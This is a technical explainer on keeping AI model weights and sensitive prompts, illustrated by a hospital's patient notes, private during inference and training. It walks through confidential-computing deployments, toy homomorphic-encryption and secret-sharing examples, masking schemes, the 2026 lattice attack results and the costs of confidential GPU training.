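It is also the most awkward to operate. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key exists only in encrypted memory and disappears if the machine restarts. The company would need to keep at least one machine holding the key running at all times, because the encrypted weights would be useless if every copy of the key were lost. A spare unencrypted copy of the weights would protect against that, but it would be an obvious target for theft.

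### Anthropic's design

In 2025 Anthropic was working on a system for accelerators that didn't all fully support confidential computing. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes two kinds of server. The API server receives the prompt, converts it to tokens and handles most of the other logic, and the inference server runs the model. Both need plaintext at some point, but Anthropic explained only how it would protect the inference server.

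Most of the software on the inference server handles only encrypted data. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts it. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the server. It accepts encrypted data, passes the decrypted data to the real chip and returns encrypted results. The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and the build system signs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

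This division lets engineers change the untrusted software every day without the risk that a mistake will expose the weights or the prompts, as long as the loader works properly. Anthropic mentions that the loader could also limit outgoing traffic from the servers that hold plaintext weights, or refuse to run a request until a safety classifier has signed it.

The loader's measurement doesn't identify the programs that the loader later runs, so an outsider who checked it would learn only that the loader accepts whatever Anthropic has signed. Anthropic would presumably also run the key server that decides which machines count as trustworthy. The design therefore protects customers much better against an intruder or a single rogue employee than against Anthropic itself. Anthropic says it is exploring systems in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. A hospital association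 or an auditor with such a server could refuse to release a key to software it hadn't approved.

The customer also still has to trust the cloud company to some extent. Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building in the meantime. Without those features, the system lacks much of the protection against cloud administrators that confidential computing is supposed to offer. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this kind, describes the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a high-level overview with no implementation that others could deploy. Anthropic called its post a sketch of early research.

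### Deployed designs

Several companies have built services on these principles. Apple, Google and Meta use them mainly for consumers' personal data, while Cohere and NVIDIA aim theirs at businesses.

| Design | Where the model runs | Main secret it protects | Hardware makers the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's data centres, now also Google Cloud | Users' requests and answers | Apple; others on Google Cloud |
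| Google Private AI Compute | Google's data centres | Users' requests and answers | AMD and Google |
| Meta Private Processing | Meta's data centres | WhatsApp messages sent to Meta's AI | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Cloud machines reserved for one customer | Business prompts and answers | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA's reference design | Machines the customer controls | Weights and business data | The processor maker and NVIDIA |

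Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the first of these in 2024, for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple wanted to protect data in its cloud much as it is protected on a customer's device. Its design adds three requirements to the basic path, and Google and Meta have adopted versions of them.

**Statelessness** means that the machine uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. Apple's servers don't let administrators log in remotely, and they discard their storage encryption keys at every restart, so anything left on a disk becomes unreadable. This has the same aim as the zero data retention described earlier, but the rule is in the software instead of a contract. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) makes this connection for smaller providers, which use attestations as evidence that they have kept their retention promises.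 Because a stateless server doesn't keep the conversation, the user's device has to store it and resend the earlier messages with each request.

**Public logs** address a weakness in attestation. A client that accepts any software its provider has signed could connect to a version built to spy on one person. Apple therefore publishes the measurement of every version in an append-only log, and its devices send data only to servers running a version in the log. To spy on someone, Apple would have to publish the malicious version where any researcher could find it. Logs also help auditors. Miller explains that stored attestations and code changes let them work out what was running on a particular day. Logs don't prevent anyone from publishing bad software, and they deter it only if somebody reads them.

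Apple's third requirement, **non-targetability**, is that an operator or intruder must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to a chosen machine. An attacker who has secretly broken into one server out of 1,000 and can control the routing could send all of a politician's requests to that server. If the service instead chooses servers without knowing whose request it is handling, each request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the compromised server, and the attacker can't choose whose requests they get.

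Hiding the user's identity takes several steps. A relay run by another company removes the user's internet address and forwards the encrypted request, which it can't read. The AI service decrypts the request inside the TEE without learning who sent it. Instead of logging in, the user presents an anonymous token that proves they may use the service without identifying them. The service also has to give everybody the same encryption keys, because a key unique to one person would let it recognise that person's requests however many relays they went through. Apple guards against this by publishing the keys in its log.

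If the relay and the AI company cooperate, they can combine what they know and undo this protection. They may also leak information by accident. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security firm NCC Group found timing differences in Google's relay that could reveal users' identities under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many other users creates a lot of noise.

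Non-targetability gives a hospital less protection than it gives an individual. A hospital that sends 2,000 notes a day to those 1,000 servers will send about two a day to the compromised one. Hiding the hospital's internet address also achieves little if its name is at the top of every page of notes.

The companies differ in how much outsiders can check. In Google's service, a Pixel phone connects to intermediary servers with AMD processors, first verifying them by attestation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The model behind them runs on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs. Google says that its TPU platform is comparable to a typical TEE and that administrators can't access the software running there. *OpenPcc* objects that these assurances are difficult to verify because the implementation is closed-source and Google doesn't offer the compiled program for inspection. For the TPUs,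 users have to trust Google as the chip designer, software author and operator.

Apple was in a similar position while it ran Private Cloud Compute on its own hardware in its own buildings. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced that it was working with Google and NVIDIA to run some of the service on Google Cloud, the first time it had used outside data centres. Apple now relies more on attestation because it needs evidence about machines in another company's buildings.

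Cohere's encrypted Model Vault, from September 2026, is the closest match to the hospital's needs. Cohere states that neither its own staff nor the cloud company can read prompts or answers. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere planned to open-source its full model-serving software so that independent auditors could check that it doesn't log or leak data. In its documentation, Cohere already describes the programs inside the virtual machine as open source, but acknowledges that some low-level components from the hardware maker and the cloud platform are closed. Attestation proves that those components are genuine and which version is running, but outsiders can't inspect them. Cohere lists the cloud company among the parties that customers don't have to trust, which is somewhat overstated if customers have to trust some of its code.

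Each Cohere customer gets dedicated machines. This removes the danger from other tenants, but it also removes the large pool of users that Apple and Google rely on to hide each individual. For example, an attacker who wants one hospital's notes knows that all of them go to that hospital's machines.

In NVIDIA's design, the customer runs the machines and the AI company is remote. The AI company sends encrypted weights and decides which measurements qualify for the key, and a key-release authority enforces that decision. The customer controls which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log, and the AI company sees neither prompts nor answers. The design protects against privileged access to the host, the network and the storage, but not against physical attacks or a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority. Excluding physical attacks is a serious limitation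 because the customer has the machine in its own building for as long as it likes. The AI company must either trust its customers not to tamper with the hardware or avoid deploying its most valuable models this way.

OpenAI has begun testing its version, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test on November 25, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The system keeps prompts and answers encrypted in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". OpenAI lists the product as an alpha, an early test version. The company is adding confidential-computing capacity for a wider release but hasn't set a date.

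Private Inference is related to Private Safety Processing, the misuse-detection system that OpenAI previewed in August. OpenAI promised a technical white paper on the misuse-detection system for September, and Miller cites that paper as a forerunner of the November test. Either the customer stores past conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, and promises that its personnel can't read the content. A program still has to read the content to assess it, so a careful customer would want an attestation for that program as well as for the model.

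In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems with such systems. Each update changes the measurement, so someone has to approve the new version before clients or key servers will accept it. Appeals are difficult because nobody at OpenAI can see the conversation that caused the alert. A hospital that believes the system has misread a toxicology report can investigate using its own records, but it may have to give OpenAI the report to dispute the decision.

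## Can encryption alone replace trust in the hardware?

A hospital that relies on confidential computing still has to trust the companies that make the chips. Homomorphic encryption would remove that need. The hospital would encrypt its notes and keep the key, the AI company would run the model on the encrypted notes, and only the hospital could decrypt the summary. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) also needs no special chips, because it divides every number between several machines so that no single machine can read it. Language models are hard to run with either method because they do billions of multiplications for each token and mix them with functions that neither method handles well.

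### Arithmetic on ciphertext

A toy scheme, far too weak for real use, shows how someone can calculate with numbers they can't read. The hospital's secret key is $p = 100{,}003$. To encrypt a number $m$ between 0 and 99, the hospital picks two random whole numbers, $t$ and $r$, and computes

$$c = pt + 100r + m$$

To decrypt, it divides $c$ by $p$ and keeps the remainder, then divides that remainder by 100. The remainder from the second division is $m$. The term $100r$ is noise, added deliberately because without it every encryption of zero would be a multiple of $p$, and anyone who collected a few could work out the key.

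Suppose the notes contain the number $x = 7$ and the model has a weight $w = 3$. With $t = 5$ and $r = 2$, the 7 becomes 500,222. With $t = 8$ and $r = 4$, the 3 becomes 800,427. The AI company can now work on the ciphertexts without knowing $p$:

- Adding them gives 1,300,649. When the hospital decrypts this, the first remainder is 610 and the second is 10, which is $7 + 3$.
- Multiplying them gives 400,391,194,794. The first remainder is 83,421 and the second is 21, which is $7 \times 3$.

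Decryption works only while the first remainder stays below $p$, and the multiplication brought it close to that limit. The two ciphertexts had remainders of 207 and 403, and their product has a remainder of 83,421. If the company multiplies again, by an encryption of 2 whose remainder is 202, the result is nearly 17 million. That number wraps around $p$ many times, so the hospital decrypts 38 instead of 42.

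A neural network layer mostly computes sums such as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, which need only these two operations. The company can reduce the noise by leaving its weights unencrypted. Multiplying 500,222 by an unencrypted 3 gives a remainder of 621 instead of 83,421, and the answer is still 21.

A language model has dozens of layers, so the noise will eventually grow too large for correct decryption, however large the key is. The standard remedy is bootstrapping. Decryption is itself a calculation, so the hospital gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server carries out the decryption under encryption. This produces a new encryption of the same number, with noise only from the bootstrapping calculation, because the decryption has removed the old noise. The server never sees the number or the key. Bootstrapping is slow because it takes a long series of operations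 on ciphertexts, and the server has to repeat it throughout the model.

Softmax causes a different difficulty. A model uses it to turn a list of scores $z_i$ into positive fractions that add up to one:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Additions and multiplications can't produce an exponential or a division exactly, so the server has to approximate them. One approximation is $e^z \approx (1 + z/2^k)^{2^k}$, which takes $k$ squarings. For $z = -1$, three squarings give 0.344 and seven give 0.366, compared with a true value of 0.368. But for $z = -20$, three squarings give about 26, when the true value is two billionths. The designer therefore has to know in advance how large the scores will get and allow enough multiplications for the worst case. Each extra multiplication adds noise, so the next bootstrap comes sooner. Alternatively, the designer can retrain the model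 to work with a cruder function, but this may make its answers worse.

The server can't detect when the summary is finished, because the token that marks the end is encrypted too. The simplest solution is for the hospital to decrypt the scores for the next token, choose a token and send it back encrypted, which requires a round trip for every token.

### Multiplying with shares

MPC hides numbers by splitting them into shares. To share $x = 7$ between two machines, the hospital picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and gives it to machine 1. It gives 45 to machine 2, because $62 + 45 = 107$ and the machines keep only the last two digits, 07. Each share alone is random and reveals nothing about the 7. The AI company shares the weight $w = 3$ in the same way.

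Adding shared numbers is easy because each machine adds its own shares. To multiply them, the machines need a "triple" prepared in advance, made up of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$, which they also hold only as shares. Here $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $c = 10$.

| Secret number | Machine 1 holds | Machine 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 7$ | 62 | 45 |
| $w = 3$ | 18 | 85 |
| $a = 2$ | 90 | 12 |
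| $b = 5$ | 31 | 74 |
| $c = 10$ | 57 | 53 |

1. Each machine subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $x$ and sends the other the result. Together they learn $d = x - a = 5$.
2. They do the same with $w$ and $b$, and learn $e = w - b = -2$.
3. Since $x = a + d$ and $w = b + e$, the product is $xw = c + db + ea + de$. With the real values this is $10 + 25 - 4 - 10 = 21$.
4. Neither machine knows $a$, $b$ or $c$, so each applies the formula to its shares, and only machine 1 adds $de$. Machine 1 gets $57 + 155 - 180 - 10 = 22$. Machine 2 gets $53 + 370 - 24 = 399$, which it shortens to 99.

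The new shares, 22 and 99, add up to 121, so the machines now hold 21 between them, though neither has the number itself. They can use these shares in the next calculation or send them to the hospital, which adds them up.

The machines see $d$ and $e$, but these reveal nothing about $x$ and $w$ as long as nobody knows $a$ and $b$. The machines must never use the same $a$ for two inputs, because subtracting one $d$ from the other would give the exact difference between the inputs. They therefore need a constant supply of new triples. A separate party can prepare these, but that requires trusting it not to pass them on. The machines can also prepare triples jointly, using more cryptography, but this takes longer.

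This assumes that the machines don't collude. If the two operators share their numbers, they can add 62 to 45 and read the patient's data. Renting both machines from one cloud company would therefore not protect the data from that company's administrators. Using two competing companies in different countries would be safer, although a capable state might break into both. The basic protocol also assumes that each machine follows the steps. A machine that adds 1 to its share changes the answer, and detecting this takes extra checks.

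### The weights

Huang and colleagues object that homomorphic methods need access to the model, which compromises its secrecy. Whether this is a problem depends on who owns the server. If the AI company owns it, the company can use its unencrypted weights without sharing them with anyone. If it rents the server from a cloud company, that company's administrators can copy the weights whether or not the notes are encrypted.

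Encrypting the weights as well doesn't easily solve this. In an ordinary homomorphic scheme, the server can only combine numbers encrypted with the same key. The notes are encrypted with the hospital's key, so the weights would have to be too, and the hospital could decrypt the model if it got hold of the encrypted copy. Some schemes can combine numbers encrypted with different keys, but they require more computation.

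In an MPC system, the hospital can run one machine and the AI company the other. The company keeps its weights, and the hospital needn't worry about collusion because it controls one of the machines. But the hospital then needs a powerful server and a fast connection for as long as the model runs, which is much of what it hoped to avoid by using the cloud. Alternatively, outside operators can run all the machines, which hold shares of both the notes and the weights. This protects both secrets from any one operator, but not from operators who collude.

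Neither method automatically proves which model produced the summary. The AI company could save money by using a smaller model, and the hospital would receive a correctly encrypted but worse summary. Attestation in a TEE can at least identify the program.

### Speed

Huang and colleagues call the computational overhead of homomorphic encryption "prohibitive" for large cloud models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. The two systems Huang and colleagues cite date from 2022 and 2023, so their judgment is weak evidence about the newest work. A rough calculation still shows why the problem is hard.

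Real homomorphic schemes use long polynomials instead of single whole numbers. A ciphertext might consist of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,500 bits each, or about 25 megabytes. It can hold 32,768 numbers, so each takes 750 bytes, compared with two bytes in an ordinary model. At that rate, one gigabyte of KV cache would grow to 375 gigabytes. The server would also have to do arithmetic on these coefficients and bootstrap the ciphertexts.

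The main burden in MPC is communication. A model with eight billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. If every multiplication used its own triple and every number took eight bytes, each machine would send 128 gigabytes per token. That would take 102 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, compared with 0.02 seconds per token for plain inference at 50 tokens a second.

Designers can avoid most of this traffic because the weights don't change. The machines disguise a weight matrix $W$ by subtracting a random matrix $B$, and reveal $W - B$ once. For each token, they then reveal only the input, disguised with a new random vector $a$. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each machine sends 33 kilobytes per token instead of 268 megabytes. Someone still has to prepare $a$ and the product $aB$ for every token, but they can do that before the hospital sends its notes.

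This doesn't help with softmax and similar functions, which require many rounds of messages, each depending on the one before. Suppose a model has 40 layers and each takes 50 rounds, so that one token takes 2,000. The waiting time alone would be:

| Arrangement | One token | A 300-token summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inference, 50 tokens a second | 0.02 seconds | 6 seconds |
| MPC in one building, 0.1 milliseconds a round | 0.2 seconds | 1 minute |
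| MPC between distant cities, 20 milliseconds a round | 40 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |

A one-minute wait might be acceptable for a discharge summary. But the fast arrangement puts both machines in one building, where one intruder or the building's owner is most likely to gain access to both. Truly independent operators will often have their machines further apart.

### Splitting or disguising the computation

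Because full encryption is slow, researchers have looked for ways to hide only part of the computation. One idea is for the hospital to run the first layers itself and send the cloud the model's intermediate numbers instead of text. But an attacker can recover the text from these numbers, as from a stolen KV cache. Huang and colleagues trained an attack called TokenInfer on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the output of the first attention layer. It recovered 98.6% of the tokens in patient notes left out of its training data. The attack is less accurate on later layers, but a hospital that ran most of the layers would have to hold most of the weights.

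Another idea is to disguise the prompt with random noise, for example by replacing some of its words. This adds little computation and requires no changes to the model. But the summary may then be about the wrong drug. The disguise may also fail to protect the prompt. In the same tests, TokenInfer still recovered 84% of the patient notes disguised by Cape, a method of this kind.

A third method, SPD, processes the prompt inside a TEE and lets an ordinary server generate the answer. This hides the prompt well but leaves the answer exposed, and the attack recovered 98.8% of the tokens in answers about patient notes. SPD also puts the model inside the client's virtual machine, which reveals the weights to the hospital.

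Huang and colleagues' own system, Talaria, divides every layer. Steps that use the weights run on an ordinary GPU, and everything else, including softmax and the KV cache, stays in a TEE that the hospital has verified. Before sending numbers to the GPU, the TEE adds a secret mask, then removes the mask's effect from the result.

The difficulty is that the TEE needs to know what the weights do to the mask, without knowing the weights. A small example shows the solution:

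1. The weights are $W = (3, 2)$, which only the GPU knows. During setup, the TEE sends the GPU a public row of numbers, $(1, 4)$. The GPU multiplies it by the weights and returns $1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 = 11$.
2. The secret input is $(7, 1)$. The TEE picks a secret number, 5, and multiplies the public row by it to get the mask $(5, 20)$. It sends the GPU the sum, $(12, 21)$.
3. The GPU computes $12 \times 3 + 21 \times 2 = 78$.
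4. The TEE subtracts $5 \times 11 = 55$ and gets 23, which is the correct answer, $7 \times 3 + 1 \times 2$.

In practice, Talaria does this with large matrices and a new secret mask for each token. With the sampling settings fixed, its answers were identical to the unprotected model's. TokenInfer's success rate against prompts fell from an average of 97.6% to 1.3%, and to 1.5% for patient notes. Talaria was also faster than SPD and than giving every client a separate protected copy of the model.

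The mask doesn't hide everything, however. In the example, it is always a multiple of the public row $(1, 4)$, so the GPU can cancel it out by taking four times the first number it received minus the second, $4 \times 12 - 21 = 27$. The same calculation on the secret input, $4 \times 7 - 1$, also gives 27, so the result reveals an exact fact about the patient's data to the cloud. Huang and colleagues describe this gap as a deliberate trade-off. Using more public rows would close it, but would also give the TEE more equations about the weights, and with enough of them it could solve for the weights exactly. In the example it has one equation, $w_1 + 4w_2 = 11$, with infinitely many solutions. If both weights were known to be whole numbers from 0 to 15, only three solutions would remain. Operators often store weights in compressed forms that allow just a few values, and the paper lists such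 compression among the kinds of outside knowledge that could identify the weights.

The low recovery rates are therefore evidence that known attacks fail, which is weaker than the guarantee homomorphic encryption offers. Talaria also assumes that the cloud follows the protocol, and it excludes side channels and physical attacks. Most importantly, it still requires trust in the hardware because it needs a TEE, which the AI company depends on as much as the hospital does. Someone who could read the numbers inside the TEE would see the true input and output of every weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, about 4,096 tokens of ordinary use would provide enough equations to calculate all the weights.

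Talaria treats the AI company and the cloud company as one party, which holds the weights. An AI company that rents GPUs from a cloud company would have to leave its weights readable on them. So Talaria could protect our hospital's notes from both companies, but not the model from the cloud company.

### The November 2026 lattice results

Homomorphic encryption replaces trust in a chip with trust that a mathematical problem is hard. In the schemes in common use, that problem is a version of learning with errors (LWE). The task in LWE is to find a secret $s$ from a table of random numbers $A$ and a list $b = As + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a list of small random errors. School algebra would recover $s$ if there were no errors, but nobody has found a fast method for the general problem with errors, even on a quantum computer. LWE is part of the branch of cryptography based on lattices,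 which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Random tables are large, so practical schemes usually give them a structure. In Ring-LWE, each row is a shifted copy of the row above, with some signs reversed. A 256-by-256 block then takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 65,536. Module-LWE uses a grid of such blocks. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern.

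On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered using AI, that does exploit it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers that includes several whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, gives the running time as roughly

$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each block, $k$ is the number of blocks across the grid and $\text{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. For a fixed $k$, this grows much more slowly than an exponential. If the exponent were exactly $\log_2 n$, raising $n$ from 256 to 1,024 would increase the attacker's work from $2^{64}$ to $2^{100}$ steps. A cost of $2^n$ would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{1024}$.

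The computation needed for the actual attack far exceeds those figures. CIRG estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of using it to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards built on Module-LWE. Older attacks need fewer operations, though still far too many to be practical. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) explains that the new attack's advantage appears only at block sizes much larger than the 256 to 1,024 that the standards use. NIST (2026) assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards.

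Experts disagree more about the future. Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and warned that people often improve impractical algorithms. According to Tsai's collection of reactions, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson added after reading the paper that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for larger $k$. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that the work had lowered Anthropic's own "long-term confidence" in the two standards. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make practical systems easier to break.

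The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) is more optimistic, and argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such discoveries strengthen the field by exposing weak assumptions. Goldwasser also has a financial interest, as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption.

A separate line of attack needs no quantum computer. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives a method for attacking some forms of Ring-LWE in slightly less than exponential time. ChatGPT wrote the note with prompting from Smart, a cryptographer. The method relies on a theorem from other recent preprints, and the note explicitly doesn't claim a practical attack.

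Common homomorphic encryption schemes such as CKKS, BFV and BGV rely on Ring-LWE, usually with the same family of structured tables that Anthropic's algorithm targets. CIRG's estimates of the resources an attack would need apply only to NIST's standards, which use different settings, so they don't establish how secure the homomorphic schemes are.

Even a break decades from now would matter, because an attacker can store encrypted data today and decrypt it then ("harvest now, decrypt later"). With homomorphic encryption, the AI company itself receives the encrypted notes and could keep them. Confidential computing has a similar weakness, because an operator can record the encrypted connection to a TEE. For ordinary connections, CIRG recommends combining two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. A homomorphic service can't easily do this, because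 the server has to compute directly on the ciphertext and a second layer of encryption would interfere with that. It could switch to unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack, but these are less efficient and homomorphic encryption is already slow.

MPC is less exposed because a single share such as 62 carries no information about the 7, however powerful the attacker's computer. But if the machines use lattice-based homomorphic encryption to prepare their triples, someone who recorded that preparation and later broke the encryption could work out $a$ and $b$, and from them the notes and the weights.

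## Can training be protected in the same ways?

The hospital also has ten years of patient records that it wants the AI company to use for further training. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the machines run a batch of text through the model, calculate how to change each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions, and adjust the weights. The gradient is the list of these calculated changes, one for every weight.

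The machines need plaintext for training, as they do for inference. Homomorphic encryption and MPC are already slow for a single summary, and they are even less practical for training because it takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token and covers far more tokens. A TEE could hide the records and the weights from the cloud company, but training is harder to fit inside one than inference is.

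### Why training is harder to enclose

A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, which have to combine their results at every step before starting the next. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, each of $n$ GPUs cuts its gradient into $n$ pieces. The GPUs pass these pieces around a ring and add them up until every GPU has the total. This takes $2(n-1)$ rounds of messages, so eight GPUs need 14 rounds. With TEEs, the sender has to encrypt each message and the receiver has to check and decrypt it.

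Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with trusted execution environments (TEEs) as without them. For GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, it took 41.6 times as long. Ordinary training hides much of the communication time by sending finished parts of the gradient while the GPU computes the rest. This barely helped with TEEs because it produces many small messages, and the machines have to secure each one separately.

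Frequent code changes are another obstacle to protecting training. The loader in a confidential inference service might go months without a change, whereas researchers change training code every day. With a TEE, someone would have to approve a new measurement after each change.

Researchers also need to examine a run's intermediate numbers and time individual operations when the model suddenly gets worse or one slow GPU holds up a thousand others. NVIDIA (2025) warns that confidential mode blocks tools such as Nsight, its program for this kind of inspection. A company could let its researchers add code that prints gradients or weights, but the TEE would then keep out the cloud provider's staff and not the company's own staff.

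### The cost on one machine

Newer hardware has made confidential training much faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training with and without the protection on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

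| Model and number format | Unprotected step | Protected step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. FP8 stores numbers in 8 bits, which is meant to speed up training. The paper's summary puts the overhead of protection at 10 to 13%, excluding the FP8 result. Asad and Grunseid recommend the 16-bit format for confidential training, and these figures clearly support that choice, because FP8 was slower even without protection.

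They attribute the entire increase to encrypted communication between GPUs. Lower bandwidth probably can't explain all of it. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce ran at 156 gigabytes a second with encryption and 185 without. Even if the GPUs did nothing except communicate, that would lengthen a step by 19%, less than the 24% increase for FP8. Delays on small messages, which rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, may account for some of the difference.

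These overheads are still far below the ones Lee and colleagues measured. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs probably explain much of the difference, though the two studies trained different models and divided the work differently.

A 13% slowdown would lengthen a 90-day training run to about 102 days. The same percentage would add about $10 million to the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. The hospital's bill would be much smaller, because further training on its records might fit on a single machine like the one in the test, so confidential training looks affordable there. An AI company training a new model from scratch can't rely on these figures, because it needs many machines.

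### More than one machine

In an ordinary cluster, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory without involving the main processor. Confidential mode blocks this because the network card is outside the TEE, and letting it read the GPU's memory would give the host a way to reach the plaintext.

The data therefore has to pass through the encrypted staging area and both machines' main processors. Asad and Grunseid report that the encrypted path between GPU and processor ran at 3.5 gigabytes a second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. They didn't measure transfers between machines, so they give no figure for how much protection slows multi-machine training.

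A rough calculation shows why the 13% may not hold. Suppose two such machines each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model and combine their gradients after every step. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 82 gigabytes, or about 10 for each of a machine's eight GPUs. Moving 10 gigabytes out of a GPU and the combined result back in would take about 0.4 seconds without protection. With protection, it would take two seconds at the faster speed and six at the slower one, on top of a step of 15.8 seconds. The GPUs could transfer some of the data while computing, but the network and any extra encryption would add time.

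A standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) may remove the detour. It lets a protected virtual machine check a device, such as a GPU or network card, and admit it to the TEE. The device can then exchange data directly with the virtual machine over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that both the GPU and the main processor must support the standard, and that any switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. For direct transfers between machines, the network card must support it too. Asad and Grunseid's machine lacked this support, and they describe TDISP as a direction rather than a measured result.

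NVIDIA's newest systems also enlarge the protected area. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, as a single security domain that isolates training data as well as models and prompts. The company promises speeds close to those of unprotected systems but gives no training times. The largest training runs need more than 72 GPUs, so they would have to connect many racks. Nertney and Gilson (2026) planned to cover a "multi-node solution" from NVIDIA in a June conference talk, along with the difficulty of attesting dozens of chips as one system. An attacker could, for example, substitute a different chip for one that has passed its check. The talk's summary has no performance figures either, so it remains unknown how much confidentiality would slow training at the scale of a leading AI model.

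### The weights before deployment

Confidential inference protects a model's weights only after someone has encrypted them for the TEE. If the company trained the model on ordinary machines, the weights existed in plaintext before that. Training programs regularly save a complete copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. Other teams may copy the model to test it. A thief who takes one of these copies doesn't need to attack the TEE.

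Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two options for models dangerous enough to need RAND's SL4 or SL5:

- Secure the training servers as well as possible, encrypt the finished weights for the inference TEE, and immediately destroy the plaintext.
- Train and finish the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that even the company that made the model never has direct access to them.

A company can harden its servers with the perimeter controls it already has, and its researchers can keep their usual tools. But the weights are exposed throughout training, and afterwards someone has to find and destroy every copy, including old checkpoints and backups. The company will also usually want to correct faults in the model or train the next version from the same weights, and each time it would have to recreate the plaintext it had destroyed.

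Training inside a TEE would close that gap, but it would also bring all the difficulties described above, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave its design out of their paper. For now, most companies will probably have to train on the hardened servers, so the secrecy of the weights will depend on access controls during training, even if the finished model runs in an excellent TEE.

### Federated learning and secure aggregation

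Hospitals can also avoid handing over their records. In federated learning, each hospital downloads the current model, trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights, known as an update. A central server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and sends out the new version for the next round.

The updates can still reveal what is in the records. A language model has a row of weights for each token it can read, and in a simple training setup the row changes only if the token occurred in the text. If the row for a rare drug's name changes, whoever runs the server can tell that the drug appears in that hospital's notes.

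Secure aggregation lets the server add up the updates without seeing any of them. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change one weight by 4, 1 and 7. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The mask is 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
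|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10, +3 | 17 |
| B | 1 | −10, +5 | −4 |
| C | 7 | −3, −5 | −1 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server gets a total of 12, and so an average of 4. It can't recover A's update, which was 4, because it doesn't have A's masks. Real systems draw masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around, like the two-digit shares in the MPC example, so a message such as 17 reveals nothing about the size of the update.

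This secrecy depends on the hospitals not cooperating with the server. If B and C both told the server their updates, it could subtract 1 and 7 from 12 to get A's update, 4. If only two hospitals took part, they would gain little, because each could subtract its own update from the total to find the other's.

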